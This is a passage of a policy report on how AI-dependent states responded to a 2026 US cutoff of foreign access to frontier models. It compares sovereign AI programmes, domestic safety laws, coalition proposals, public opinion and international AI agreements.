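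The EU and Canada both launched their building programmes shortly before the cutoff. The EU launched its "tech sovereignty" plan at the start of June to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers, including American cloud and AI companies. *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage* (2026), a briefing note from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, dates the launch of the national strategy to 4 June and promises AI "developed and governed on our own terms". If either government had launched its plan two weeks later, almost everyone would have called it a reaction to the cutoff, which shows how easily this kind of evidence can mislead.

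The order could still have strengthened these programmes. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and used it to argue for AI sovereignty, and a minister who wants money for a data centre now has a stronger argument to make to the treasury. But data centres take years to plan and build, so a shift towards building might show up only in later budgets, which makes the zero in the table weaker evidence than it looks.

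Tariff disputes with the Trump administration since 2025 had already given Canada and the EU reasons to want other suppliers of many things besides AI. After the cutoff, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that the situation with Mythos and Fable showed what could happen with overreliance on certain models. He said it was never a good idea to have only one option, a message people would hear from him "over and over again". Yet Canada was also trying to get more American AI, and had been seeking closer ties with Anthropic. Global News quotes Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, describing constructive talks with the company, and the government had received Mythos earlier in June (Rieger 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*).

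### Britain's second cutoff and its call for a G20 deal

Britain had another dispute with Washington over access, one more directly relevant to safety agreements. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. In late September, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others to stop giving the institute new models, arguing that the developers were American and the United States should check their systems first. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to its new model, Mythos 5.1.

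Washington had dropped the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited a British newspaper. The interruption was short, but it showed a problem for any agreement that relies on outside testers. Britain has one of the world's best-known testing bodies, yet a request from the supplier's government was enough to keep that body from testing a model before release. To prevent this, a treaty would have to give inspectors a right of access that no single member could suspend.

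On 30 November the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree on the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he wants the G20, which includes China, to reach a deal in 2027, when Britain will chair it. Of the seven actions in the table, this comes closest to supporting an international safety agreement. Unlike Macron's platform, the deal would include China and concern what AI does, not only who has it.

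Burnham gave reasons for the proposal other than losing access twice in one year. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) prints the exchange, in which he read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had just sent. In it, the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that nobody knew how far this would go. Burnham also said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. Britain had also changed leaders since Evian, where Keir Starmer had represented it. Any of these could explain the proposal, so it may not be a delayed effect of the cutoffs.

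The proposal is also far from a binding commitment. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) presents a principle for nations to support, which a government could endorse without halting any training runs. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found ministers struggling in October to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) describes the G20 presidency as a real opportunity, but only if Britain can bring in the United States and China.

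### Building, rules, or a place on the list

Many commentators expected the cutoff to push allies to build their own AI capacity. Policy Magazine's *The Lesson for Canada in the Anthropic Ban* argues that a supplier can revoke access but cannot take away a capability a country has developed itself, and predicts faster investment in domestic computing power, open-weight models and regional alliances. This argument is sound but applies only partly to the programmes that followed. With a data centre full of Nvidia chips, Canada could lose access to one model and run another if it had one, but it could still lose its next shipment of chips.

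Others hoped the cutoff would lead to cooperation. In July, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that disruption generates new coalitions, and recommended that middle powers use a United Nations meeting that month to prepare for shared crises. It also acknowledged that allies would naturally compete for access to powerful models, which better describes what they did at Evian. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* treats the trusted-partner idea as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. An ally accepted as a trusted partner would regain access and have less reason to demand rules on behalf of the countries left out.

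The dated actions give a little support to the prediction about rules and almost none, so far, to the prediction about building. They show most clearly that allies are trying to restore the relationship they had before 12 June. This is consistent with the supplier having no close substitute and with fear of AI-driven cyberattacks. A government that expects attackers to have such models soon will want the best one for its own defenders immediately, whatever it thinks about sovereignty or treaties.

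The cutoff has a serious flaw as a test because the United States cut off every foreign country at once, so no similar states kept their access for comparison with the six. The six were also all American partners with years of cooperation to fall back on. India, which had organisations in the Mythos programme but no alliance with the United States, might have drawn a harsher lesson. A two-year cutoff could also have changed German and Japanese budgets, which the 18-day cutoff did not.

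The order also had nothing to do with how allies behaved. Miller's sanctions research and the race models both suggest that dependence restrains a state when the state can keep its supply by complying. In June, no ally could have kept Fable 5 by being more careful with AI, because the order was triggered by a flaw that one American company had found in another's product. Cutoffs like this one give states less reason to accept restraint in return for a promise of access.

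## Sovereign AI programmes and what they buy

Most large dependent states were spending on sovereign AI before the June cutoff. Of six programmes in rich and middle-income countries, only South Korea's comes close to racing.

| Programme | Main public money | Chips | Models so far | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for a frontier project starting in 2027 | 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips | Eight notable models in 2025 | Attempt at the frontier |
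| India | $1.25 billion over five years | More than 38,000, shared among many users | Sarvam's models for Indian languages | Local language and industry |
| France and the EU | Up to €10 billion for up to seven "gigafactories" | Over 100,000 planned per site | Mistral's models | Insurance against a cutoff |
| Canada | C$2 billion for computing power, announced in 2024 | National supercomputer planned | Cohere's business models | Insurance and industry |
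| United Kingdom | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI unit | About 5,400 in its largest public AI supercomputer | No national model | Bargaining asset |
| Switzerland | At least 20 million francs, plus time on a public supercomputer | About 10,700 in that machine | Apertus | Local language and research |

All six programmes rely on American-designed chips, mostly Nvidia's. The amounts cover different periods and purposes, so they give only a rough idea of scale. The descriptions are judgments about what the money can achieve, and ministers usually claim several purposes.

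### South Korea's attempt at the frontier

South Korea began a national model project in 2025 as a contest in which several teams received chips and data and judges eliminated the weakest at each stage. The two finalists were to get 1,000 chips each throughout 2027. By the autumn of 2026 the government had decided that this was too little. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), officials and companies agreed that the competition had changed completely since Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April. The teams said competing at the frontier would mean pooling the country's resources.

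The result is a separate South Korean frontier project. The state will invest 4.7 trillion won for a share of ownership, possibly in a new company that brings the leading developers together, and the companies must match the money. South Korea thus started a major new building programme after the June cutoff, unlike Canada, Japan and the large European states. But its officials cite the size of the competition, which was already clear in April, so the project is weak evidence that the cutoff caused governments to build.

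Officials differ on how ambitious the project is. Stan (2026) reports in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* that President Lee Jae Myung wants a model with world-leading performance and calls it a national strategic asset. Nam describes the target as the leading Chinese open-source models, which trail the best American ones by months. A South Korean model that matched the Chinese models would still trail the American ones, but it would be close enough to serve as more than a backup.

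Lee promised a much larger total of 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) for AI, chips and data centres in 2027, nearly double the 2026 figure. The science ministry's own AI budget rises by 84% to 9.4 trillion won, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, and 5.6 trillion of that is for top-level models and technology. The rest goes to uses such as robotics, public services and universities, so the headline total is a poor measure of racing.

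Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December and removed 6.4 trillion won of spending from the new Future Response Fund, which was due to supply the frontier AI money. Edaily's *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관* (2026) attributes much of this cut to moving 11 projects, including child and marriage benefits, into other budgets, so most of the AI money may have survived.

Most of the fund's income will be extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom. In effect, South Korea is using the profits from selling memory chips to American AI companies to compete with those companies. A worldwide halt to frontier training could therefore end South Korea's own project and reduce the chip sales that pay for it. It would have more to give up under a treaty than any other state in the table, and more reason to ask for compensation.

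The plans were still vague in October. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*, reports that an opposition lawmaker asked for records of who had approved the project and how. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that he had proposed it himself, that it was still at the ideas stage, and that officials had not yet written up minutes for some meetings.

### South Korea's budget beside Anthropic's

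Josh You estimates that Anthropic, one of the leading American developers but much smaller than Amazon or Google, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. By comparison, South Korea's 4.7 trillion won is worth $3.48 billion.

- At $10 billion a quarter, Anthropic spends about $109 million a day, so it would get through South Korea's whole contribution in 32 days.
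- Over a year, the same rate comes to $40 billion. South Korea's contribution is 8.7% of that, or about 17% if the companies match it in full.
- Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold each year. If that continued, it would spend about $145 billion in 2027. South Korea would then have 2.4% as much, or 4.8% with matching money.

Growth that fast may well not last, so the comparison with a quarter's spending is more reliable than the one with 2027. Part of Anthropic's spending also goes to serving paying customers. Even so, on either comparison South Korea would have to be much more efficient than Anthropic to keep up.

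The difference in chips is similar. At 16-bit precision, a common number format in training, a Rubin chip can do about 4 quadrillion calculations a second, so the 10,000 in South Korea's new machine could do about 40 quintillion. In October 2025 Amazon said the cluster it had built for Anthropic contained nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips. Together, those could do about 330 quintillion. South Korea's machine would have about an eighth of the computing power of one cluster that Anthropic was already using more than a year earlier.

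Still, 10,000 Rubin chips would be enough to train a very large model. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they could do 10^26 calculations in about ten weeks. The shortage would matter more before and after the final training run, because developers also use a great deal of compute on experiments to decide what to train and on serving the finished model. A company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many experiments of the same size. AI also does part of the research now, and the number of chips determines how much of it AI can do.

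South Korea has budgeted 3.85 trillion won for the chips, or about $285,000 each. That is more than eight times the launch price of an H100, so the budget presumably also covers servers, networking and other costs. Leading chips are typically used for frontier training for only about four years, so the state will have to pay again if it wants to stay in the race.

Insuring against a cutoff costs much less. South Korea plans to spend 250 billion won, about a twentieth of the frontier budget, on a public service that gives everyone a chatbot and AI agents built on Korean models. The science ministry expects this to cover renting about 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips and to serve 10 million people a day, roughly a fifth of the population. If American companies withdrew their models, this service would keep many ordinary uses of AI running, though not the most advanced cyber defences.

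### What the other five programmes buy

India's programme is broad and relatively cheap. It lets researchers, start-ups and public bodies rent chips at subsidised prices, and supports companies such as Sarvam that build models for Indian languages. Chatham House describes the $1.25 billion strategy as a way to widen access outside the big cities through public-private partnerships and homegrown models. India's programme has more chips than South Korea plans for its frontier project, but many are older designs and they are shared among many users. They are enough to run services such as farming advice in Marathi, but not to develop models that keep up with Anthropic's.

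The French government doesn't own Mistral, France's leading AI developer, but treats it as a national champion. Mistral trains capable models and has begun to sell European computing power and host other companies' models. Brookings notes that it increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for money and customers. The large AI campus that France is building also has foreign backers, including an Emirati investment fund and Nvidia. France will gain legal authority over the site, and perhaps some bargaining power, but it will still need American chips.

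The EU's main contribution is its plan for gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running AI. In February 2025, the European Commission hoped to raise €20 billion for them. Its July 2026 tender offers up to €10 billion of EU and national money and aims to attract at least €20 billion from investors. Brookings points out that the public commitment has fallen, while five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. The full €30 billion, spread over several years, is about 5% of what those companies expect to invest in that one year.

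Timetables have slipped too. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, forecast five gigafactories with more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. Brookings now expects the first to open around mid-2028. A government that wants protection against a cutoff would have to wait at least another 18 months for these machines.

Canada's programme combines public supercomputers, help for companies that need computing power, and support for Cohere, a Toronto company that sells models to businesses and governments. The programme makes sense as insurance because most government work does not need the best model. But Canada still seeks access to Anthropic's models, which suggests that ministers do not regard Cohere as a full substitute.

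Britain seems to be investing more than building. According to *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026), the government's Sovereign AI unit works like a venture capital firm and has invested in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. Isomorphic belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the investment doesn't make Britain independent, but it does give Britain a stake in something valuable, which can help in bargaining. Britain's AI Security Institute is also a bargaining asset because developers benefit from its tests, although Washington's request in September showed how easily an outside tester can lose its access.

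Switzerland has the smallest budget and the most open model. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with its training data and methods. The model comes in two sizes and covers more than 1,000 languages. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Apertus was not a frontier model even when it was released, but hospitals or courts can inspect how it was made and run it on their own machines, where nobody abroad can switch it off.

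### How far safety duties reach

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced systems, trained with at least 10^26 calculations, must identify, assess and reduce risks and have a system for managing them. The planned cluster could reach that threshold in a single training run, so the frontier project may be among the first Korean projects to face these duties. However, the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, about $22,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. The law also exempts AI used solely for defence or national security, which matters because the science ministry gives security as one reason for the project.

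The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 calculations. Developers of models above it must test for and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Mistral faces the same rules as OpenAI when it sells a model of that size in Europe. The strongest evidence against calling the European programme a race is that Europe is enforcing some of the strictest rules on its own developers while paying for more computing power.

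India, Canada and the United Kingdom rely more on guidelines, voluntary codes and tests that companies agree to. Their national programmes are also less likely to produce a model dangerous enough for such rules to matter soon.

Developers can comply with all of these rules and still build more capable models, so domestic safety law is a poor guide to whether a government would accept international limits. Apertus, a Swiss university project, would be treated very differently under the two. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, so the larger version, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 6 × 10^24 calculations. That is below the EU and South Korean thresholds but about six times the maximum in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. The limit they consider strict enough to stop superintelligence would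 therefore have prohibited a project that nobody would describe as racing.

States with modest programmes could therefore have something to lose from a treaty, but their budgets show only what they want while no treaty exists, not how they would respond to one. A government spending $3.5 billion on a frontier model might refuse any limit, or it might have started the project partly to have something to trade. A better sign of willingness to stop would be a clause that suspends the programme if others accept the same limits, and a government would give up little by publishing one.

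### Pooling money, machines and customers

Pooling resources is the obvious response to the gap in spending. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book and serving it to printing copies. Countries could share the large one-off cost of training, then each run their own copy under their own laws. The article also counts 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. This overstates the talent available, because a French scientist at an American company counts towards the 87 and might not want to move home. The article's main precedents are the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus, which let European states do together what none could afford alone.

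Anton Leicht estimates that a competitive frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus another $100 billion for every six months of delay. This is much more than the few billion dollars that the article expects a training run to cost, because he includes the chips, data centres and staff needed to stay at the frontier. He guesses very roughly that the hardware would be 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, 300 times the number in South Korea's project. Spending $125 billion a year would take around 0.4% of the combined economic output of an ideal coalition, which would include the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan.

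They could afford that, but Leicht doubts they will pay. Their treasuries would have to borrow for a speculative project with no clear way to earn the money back. The United States could refuse to license the chips, stop the project's engineers from using American coding agents, or retaliate with tariffs or by withholding intelligence. Leicht thinks the coalition would need to threaten to restrict exports of Dutch lithography machines or Korean memory in return. He calls the same threat economic suicide when others propose using it to get a ban on superintelligence. The difference may be that Washington could easily end the dispute if the coalition only wanted supplies to keep flowing, but not if it wanted American development to stop.

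Actual cooperation between governments is much more modest. In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, which covers research, talent and secure computing power. The two countries complement each other fairly well. Canada has cheap electricity, strong research institutes and Cohere, and Germany has large industrial customers and Jupiter, a public supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips. But neither makes the most advanced AI chips, and the declaration doesn't commit either of them to buy a shared cluster or train a shared model. The alliance could grow into a larger project, or it could produce little more than some useful research grants.

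At their broader autumn summit, Canada and the European Union (2026) issued a joint statement from Montréal on 30 October launching an "Alliance for the Future", meant to create a common space for prosperity and economic security. They promised to reduce shared vulnerabilities, build more integrated supply chains, and apply reciprocity in the industrial sectors where both want closer cooperation. They also agreed to keep coordinating in the G7 and G20. A draft that the Canadian Press obtained two weeks earlier had focused on cloud computing, AI and critical minerals, according to CTV News' *Canada-EU summit to focus on cloud, AI & critical minerals* (2026). For AI, the alliance matters mainly as a framework for diversifying suppliers. Reciprocity could eventually give Canadian AI companies better access to European public contracts, and European AI companies better access to Canadian ones.

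Brookings's plan for Europe, Japan and South Korea centres on public contracts. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works each year. The public money for gigafactories equals 0.5% of that, so redirecting 1% of purchases to AI suppliers would bring them twice that amount every year. Governments would promise a fixed share of their purchases in areas such as power grids, telecommunications and defence, and open those tenders to each other's companies. Suppliers could then borrow against guaranteed orders, as Airbus did against its first aircraft sales.

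Brookings favours concentrating on AI for factories, robots and infrastructure, because American companies are less dominant there than in chatbots. It would start with Noetra, a Japanese project backed by 44 companies and organisations that plans to release a robotics model around 2030. Noetra's planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, which shows the limits of this approach. A hospital that chose a Japanese robot over an American or Chinese one could still depend on American export licences for the next version.

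World trade rules restrict favouritism in public purchasing, and Brookings wants governments to make full use of the national security exceptions. The United States might also object. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter telling members of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, that they could not also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The State Department may never have sent the letter, which was apparently aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, but its wording could also cover a joint purchasing scheme among allies or a safety agreement that the United States disliked.

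Liu, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, argues that no country can achieve full self-reliance in AI and that attempting it can turn ordinary trade into a weapon. Liu recommends that small coalitions instead combine the parts of the supply chain that each member does well, and cites the supply of optical components for AI chips, which runs through French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies. To show how coercion breaks up supply chains, Liu points to Japan's 2019 decision to restrict exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which led South Korea to develop its own suppliers. The case also shows that a state can replace a foreign supplier when the product is narrow enough. Reproducing Nvidia, TSMC and ASML would be much harder than learning to make a few chemicals, so Liu's conclusion about full self-reliance is hard to dispute.

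### Would a shared model add a racer or a voice for limits?

A procurement scheme for robots would have little effect on the race to superintelligence, but a shared frontier model could change it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a newcomer that gets close to the top two makes everyone less safe. A shared model would also add another set of weights to steal and another government project with secrets to keep. Stopping would be politically harder, because ministers who had persuaded voters to spend $500 billion on a strategic asset would not want to shut it down just as it began to work. Leicht would give the project as much independence as a private company so that it could move quickly, but this would also give its member governments fewer chances to slow it down.

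The opposite case is that a competitive AI model would give a coalition of followers something to offer. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader makes a deal when a follower is close enough to worry it, and such a coalition would be that close. It could offer to stop development if the United States and China also stopped, and could expect them to respond. Its scientists would know from experience how dangerous the systems were and which limits inspectors could check. The project might also attract researchers who dislike working in a race between private companies.

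Shared ownership could also make restraint easier. Brookings suggests that members of a joint effort approve major spending by supermajority. If that meant two-thirds of the votes, any group with more than a third could block funding for a dangerous training run. Foreign governments have no such vote at Anthropic or OpenAI. But a minority that blocked a run could come under great pressure from members afraid of falling behind, and American developers would continue in the meantime.

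A shared project would probably add another competitor to the race unless its founders wrote limits into it at the start. Members will find it easiest to agree on a duty to stop early on, before they have spent the money and the project employs thousands of people. They could publish the conditions under which they would halt, admit outside inspectors from the beginning, and require a vote before each increase in scale. These terms would give members more influence in arguing for limits even while they were still building, whereas a project without them would mostly give members more reason to delay supporting limits until they had caught up.

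If the project never reached the frontier, which is likely given the size of the gap, neither case would apply, and the project would be an expensive form of insurance.

### What the public wants

Governments also have to consider voters, whose views on AI are more worried than those in most national AI strategies. In the first half of 2025, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed adults in 25 countries, including all the states in the table except Switzerland. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 16% were more excited than concerned. Most of the rest were equally concerned and excited.

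About half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16% of South Koreans were, the lowest share in the survey. South Korea also has the most ambitious of the six programmes. Low public concern may make it easier to spend public money on a frontier model, though people may also be optimistic because the government has promoted AI successfully. Polling by Ipsos has found a similar pattern: people in English-speaking countries are generally more nervous about AI, and people in much of Asia are more excited. On this evidence, calls for strict limits should win public support more easily in Canada or Britain than in South Korea or India.

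Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. In India, 89% trusted their own government. These answers weaken the case for any agreement that leaves enforcement to the United States and China, as MIRI's design would at first. They also suggest that the EU would be a more acceptable inspector than either.

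People who trust a government to regulate AI may not want it to sign a treaty, and Pew did not ask whether they would accept slower progress or fewer data-centre jobs in return for safety. Pew also ran the survey a year before Mythos and the June cutoff, events that may have made people more worried about AI and less willing to rely on the United States for it.

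## Votes and signatures on AI agreements since 2023

Since 2023, nearly all states that depend on others for AI computing power have had an AI agreement to vote on or sign, and most have joined at least one statement, treaty or organisation. None of these requires anyone to limit dangerous AI, so joining one is weaker evidence that a state wants limits than it might seem.

| Agreement | Who joined | Binding? | What anyone checks | Main content |
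|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No | Nothing | Shared concern about severe risks |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | No | Nothing | Plans to define levels of severe risk |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60, including China, without the United States or Britain | No | Nothing | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
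| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | More than 80, including the United States and China | No | Nothing | Access, growth, voluntary safety |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 21 signatories, one ratification by mid-2026 | Yes, once in force | Governments' own reports | Human rights and democracy |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Open to all 193 UN members | No | Nothing | Evidence and discussion |
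| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), 2026 | 38 founding members, led by China | Yes, on membership and dues | Nothing | Technology and training |
| Pax Silica, 2025 | About 25 signatories, led by the United States | No | Nothing yet | Supply chains |

### Summit declarations

At the first AI summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, governments acknowledged that the most capable models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to support shared research on the risks. Kenya, Indonesia, Japan and the Netherlands signed, as did the United States and China. Britain chose the guests, so countries that didn't sign may not have been invited.

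Ministers came closest to discussing limits in Seoul six months later. They planned to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, for instance because it could help someone make a biological weapon. They hoped to have proposals to discuss before the next summit, in Paris. China attended the Seoul meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain both refused to sign it. The United States warned against too much regulation. The British government complained that the text was vague on global governance and weak on national security, so its refusal should not be counted as opposition to safety rules.

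The non-binding New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 attracted the most support. MeriTalk, an American outlet that covers government technology, reports that the United States, China, the EU, Britain, Russia and Iran all signed it. One of its seven "pillars" is secure and trusted AI. The others include wider access to AI resources, economic growth and training.

The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, partly because more countries were invited, while the commitments on severe risks became weaker. A text that the United States, China, Russia and Iran could all accept within a few days was unlikely to restrict any of them.

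### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The convention's ten original signatories included the United States, Britain, Norway, Israel and the EU (Eunews, 2024). Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

The Council of Europe (2026) counts 21 signatories to its AI convention, "including all G7 members", and one ratification. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* does not list France, Germany or Italy as individual signatories, so the claim about the G7 must rely on the EU having signed for them. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that fewer than half of the eligible states have signed, but this understates support because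 the EU's single signature covers 27 countries.

The Council of Europe's AI convention has not yet taken effect. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified in May 2026 but is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from members such as Norway or Britain. Until the convention takes effect, only members, the EU and the few outside states that helped negotiate the text can sign. India, Kenya and South Korea are not among them, so their missing signatures are not evidence of whether they want binding rules.

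Article 3 contains the main exemptions. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a dangerous model for a year before most of the convention's duties applied.

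Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option when it signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Each member must consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but decides for itself. Members set up national oversight and report on their own progress to a conference of the parties, with no foreign inspection of data centres.

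The EU gave up very little by ratifying the treaty, since its own AI Act already imposes stricter duties on developers. A country with no AI law would have more work to do, but it would mostly have to change how its ministries and companies use AI, and it could keep building more capable models.

### The United Nations panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN General Assembly has passed most of its AI resolutions without a vote. In 2024 it adopted an American resolution on trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, each with more than a hundred co-sponsors. In August 2025 it adopted Resolution 79/325, again without a vote, which created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance. These decisions can't be used to compare dependent states with other states, because no state had to take a side.

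In a recorded vote in February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. Many of the 117 rely on American chips and some on American troops, so dependence did not stop them from publicly opposing their main supplier. They gave up little by doing so, however, because the panel assesses evidence on civilian AI and has no authority over any government or company.

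*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel presented a report warning that methods for controlling AI agents were lagging behind what the agents could do. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they did not want to politicise the evidence.

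Delegates in Geneva asked for different things:

- Costa Rica wanted "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning that countries would use the same terms, comparable risk categories and compatible reports of AI incidents.
- The EU wanted an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.
- The United States stressed adoption, economic growth and individual liberty.
- China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries.

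Secretary-General António Guterres also called for guaranteed access for developing countries. Costa Rica's proposal is the most interesting of these because the country has almost no computing power and the proposal would be useful in a safety regime. It would be useful because inspectors cannot easily compare incidents if every country defines them differently. However, the proposal would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

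Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups, including companies, academics and campaigners, put safety first. This is the best available evidence on what governments wanted from the dialogue, but it pools rich and poor states, and a ranking cannot show how they would vote on a limit. A government without computing power could reasonably rank capacity-building first and still want an agreement to stop other countries from building AI that could kill its citizens.

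The meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the proposal but acknowledges that such a dialogue cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. The Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### Beijing's organisation and Washington's partnership

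On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva meeting opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create WAICO. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists eight more that joined soon afterwards, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency.

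According to Magliveras's article-by-article review of the agreement, members will meet in a council that tries to decide by consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority of those voting. They will pay annual contributions and can leave with a year's notice. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, coordinating standards, training people and supporting open-source development. One of its stated purposes is to address AI's risks together, but none of its functions involves limiting development or carrying out inspections.

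The agreement therefore obliges members to pay dues but does not prohibit them from training dangerous models, so its binding force matters little for safety. It needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China became the first to ratify when its legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. Magliveras worries that an organisation with three active members would defeat the purpose of a multilateral body. If all 38 ratified, two-thirds of them would have to attend for a decision, which could then pass with 18 votes.

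WAICO could still influence safety rules later. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, argues that China can use WAICO to make its approach to governance seem normal, by training officials and setting technical standards that members then support elsewhere. If that happens, a government that joined for the training might later support China's position in treaty talks. The forecast is plausible, but WAICO is too new to have a track record.

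Pax Silica began in Washington in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025), they agree to cooperate on minerals, chips, energy and data centres, and say that they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". The declaration places no limits on AI, and its promise of access, like the NPT's promise of nuclear technology, sets no quantities or dates.

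Ten more partners joined Pax Silica at a second summit in June 2026, including the Netherlands, Germany, Chile, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the EU itself signed on 25 June. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August.

At the same summit, 35 countries, including the United States, signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). The signatories aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and more access to computing power. India had signed a similar statement with the United States in February, on the day it joined Pax Silica, according to Asianet Newsable. India was hosting the New Delhi summit at the time.

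Pax Silica has little money or administrative structure so far. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean calls it the best-placed group of its kind, while acknowledging complaints that it is non-binding and unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico. Tanner and colleagues describe a first round of three funding agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million. One aim is to certify the origin of shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. For now, these records are meant to get trusted goods through customs faster, but similar records could one day help inspectors find hidden data centres.

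### Whether dependence goes with joining

The next table covers four states from each group of dependent states, followed by the two leaders. A dash means no known signature. "Not open" means the state cannot yet sign the convention.

| State | Group | Bletchley | Council of Europe convention | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Far behind | Signed | Not open | Signed | – |
| Indonesia | Far behind | Signed | Not open | Signed | – |
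| Kazakhstan | Far behind | – | Not open | Signed | Signed |
| Costa Rica | Far behind | – | – | – | Signed |
| France | Catching up | Signed | Through the EU | – | Through the EU |
| United Kingdom | Catching up | Signed | Signed | – | Signed |
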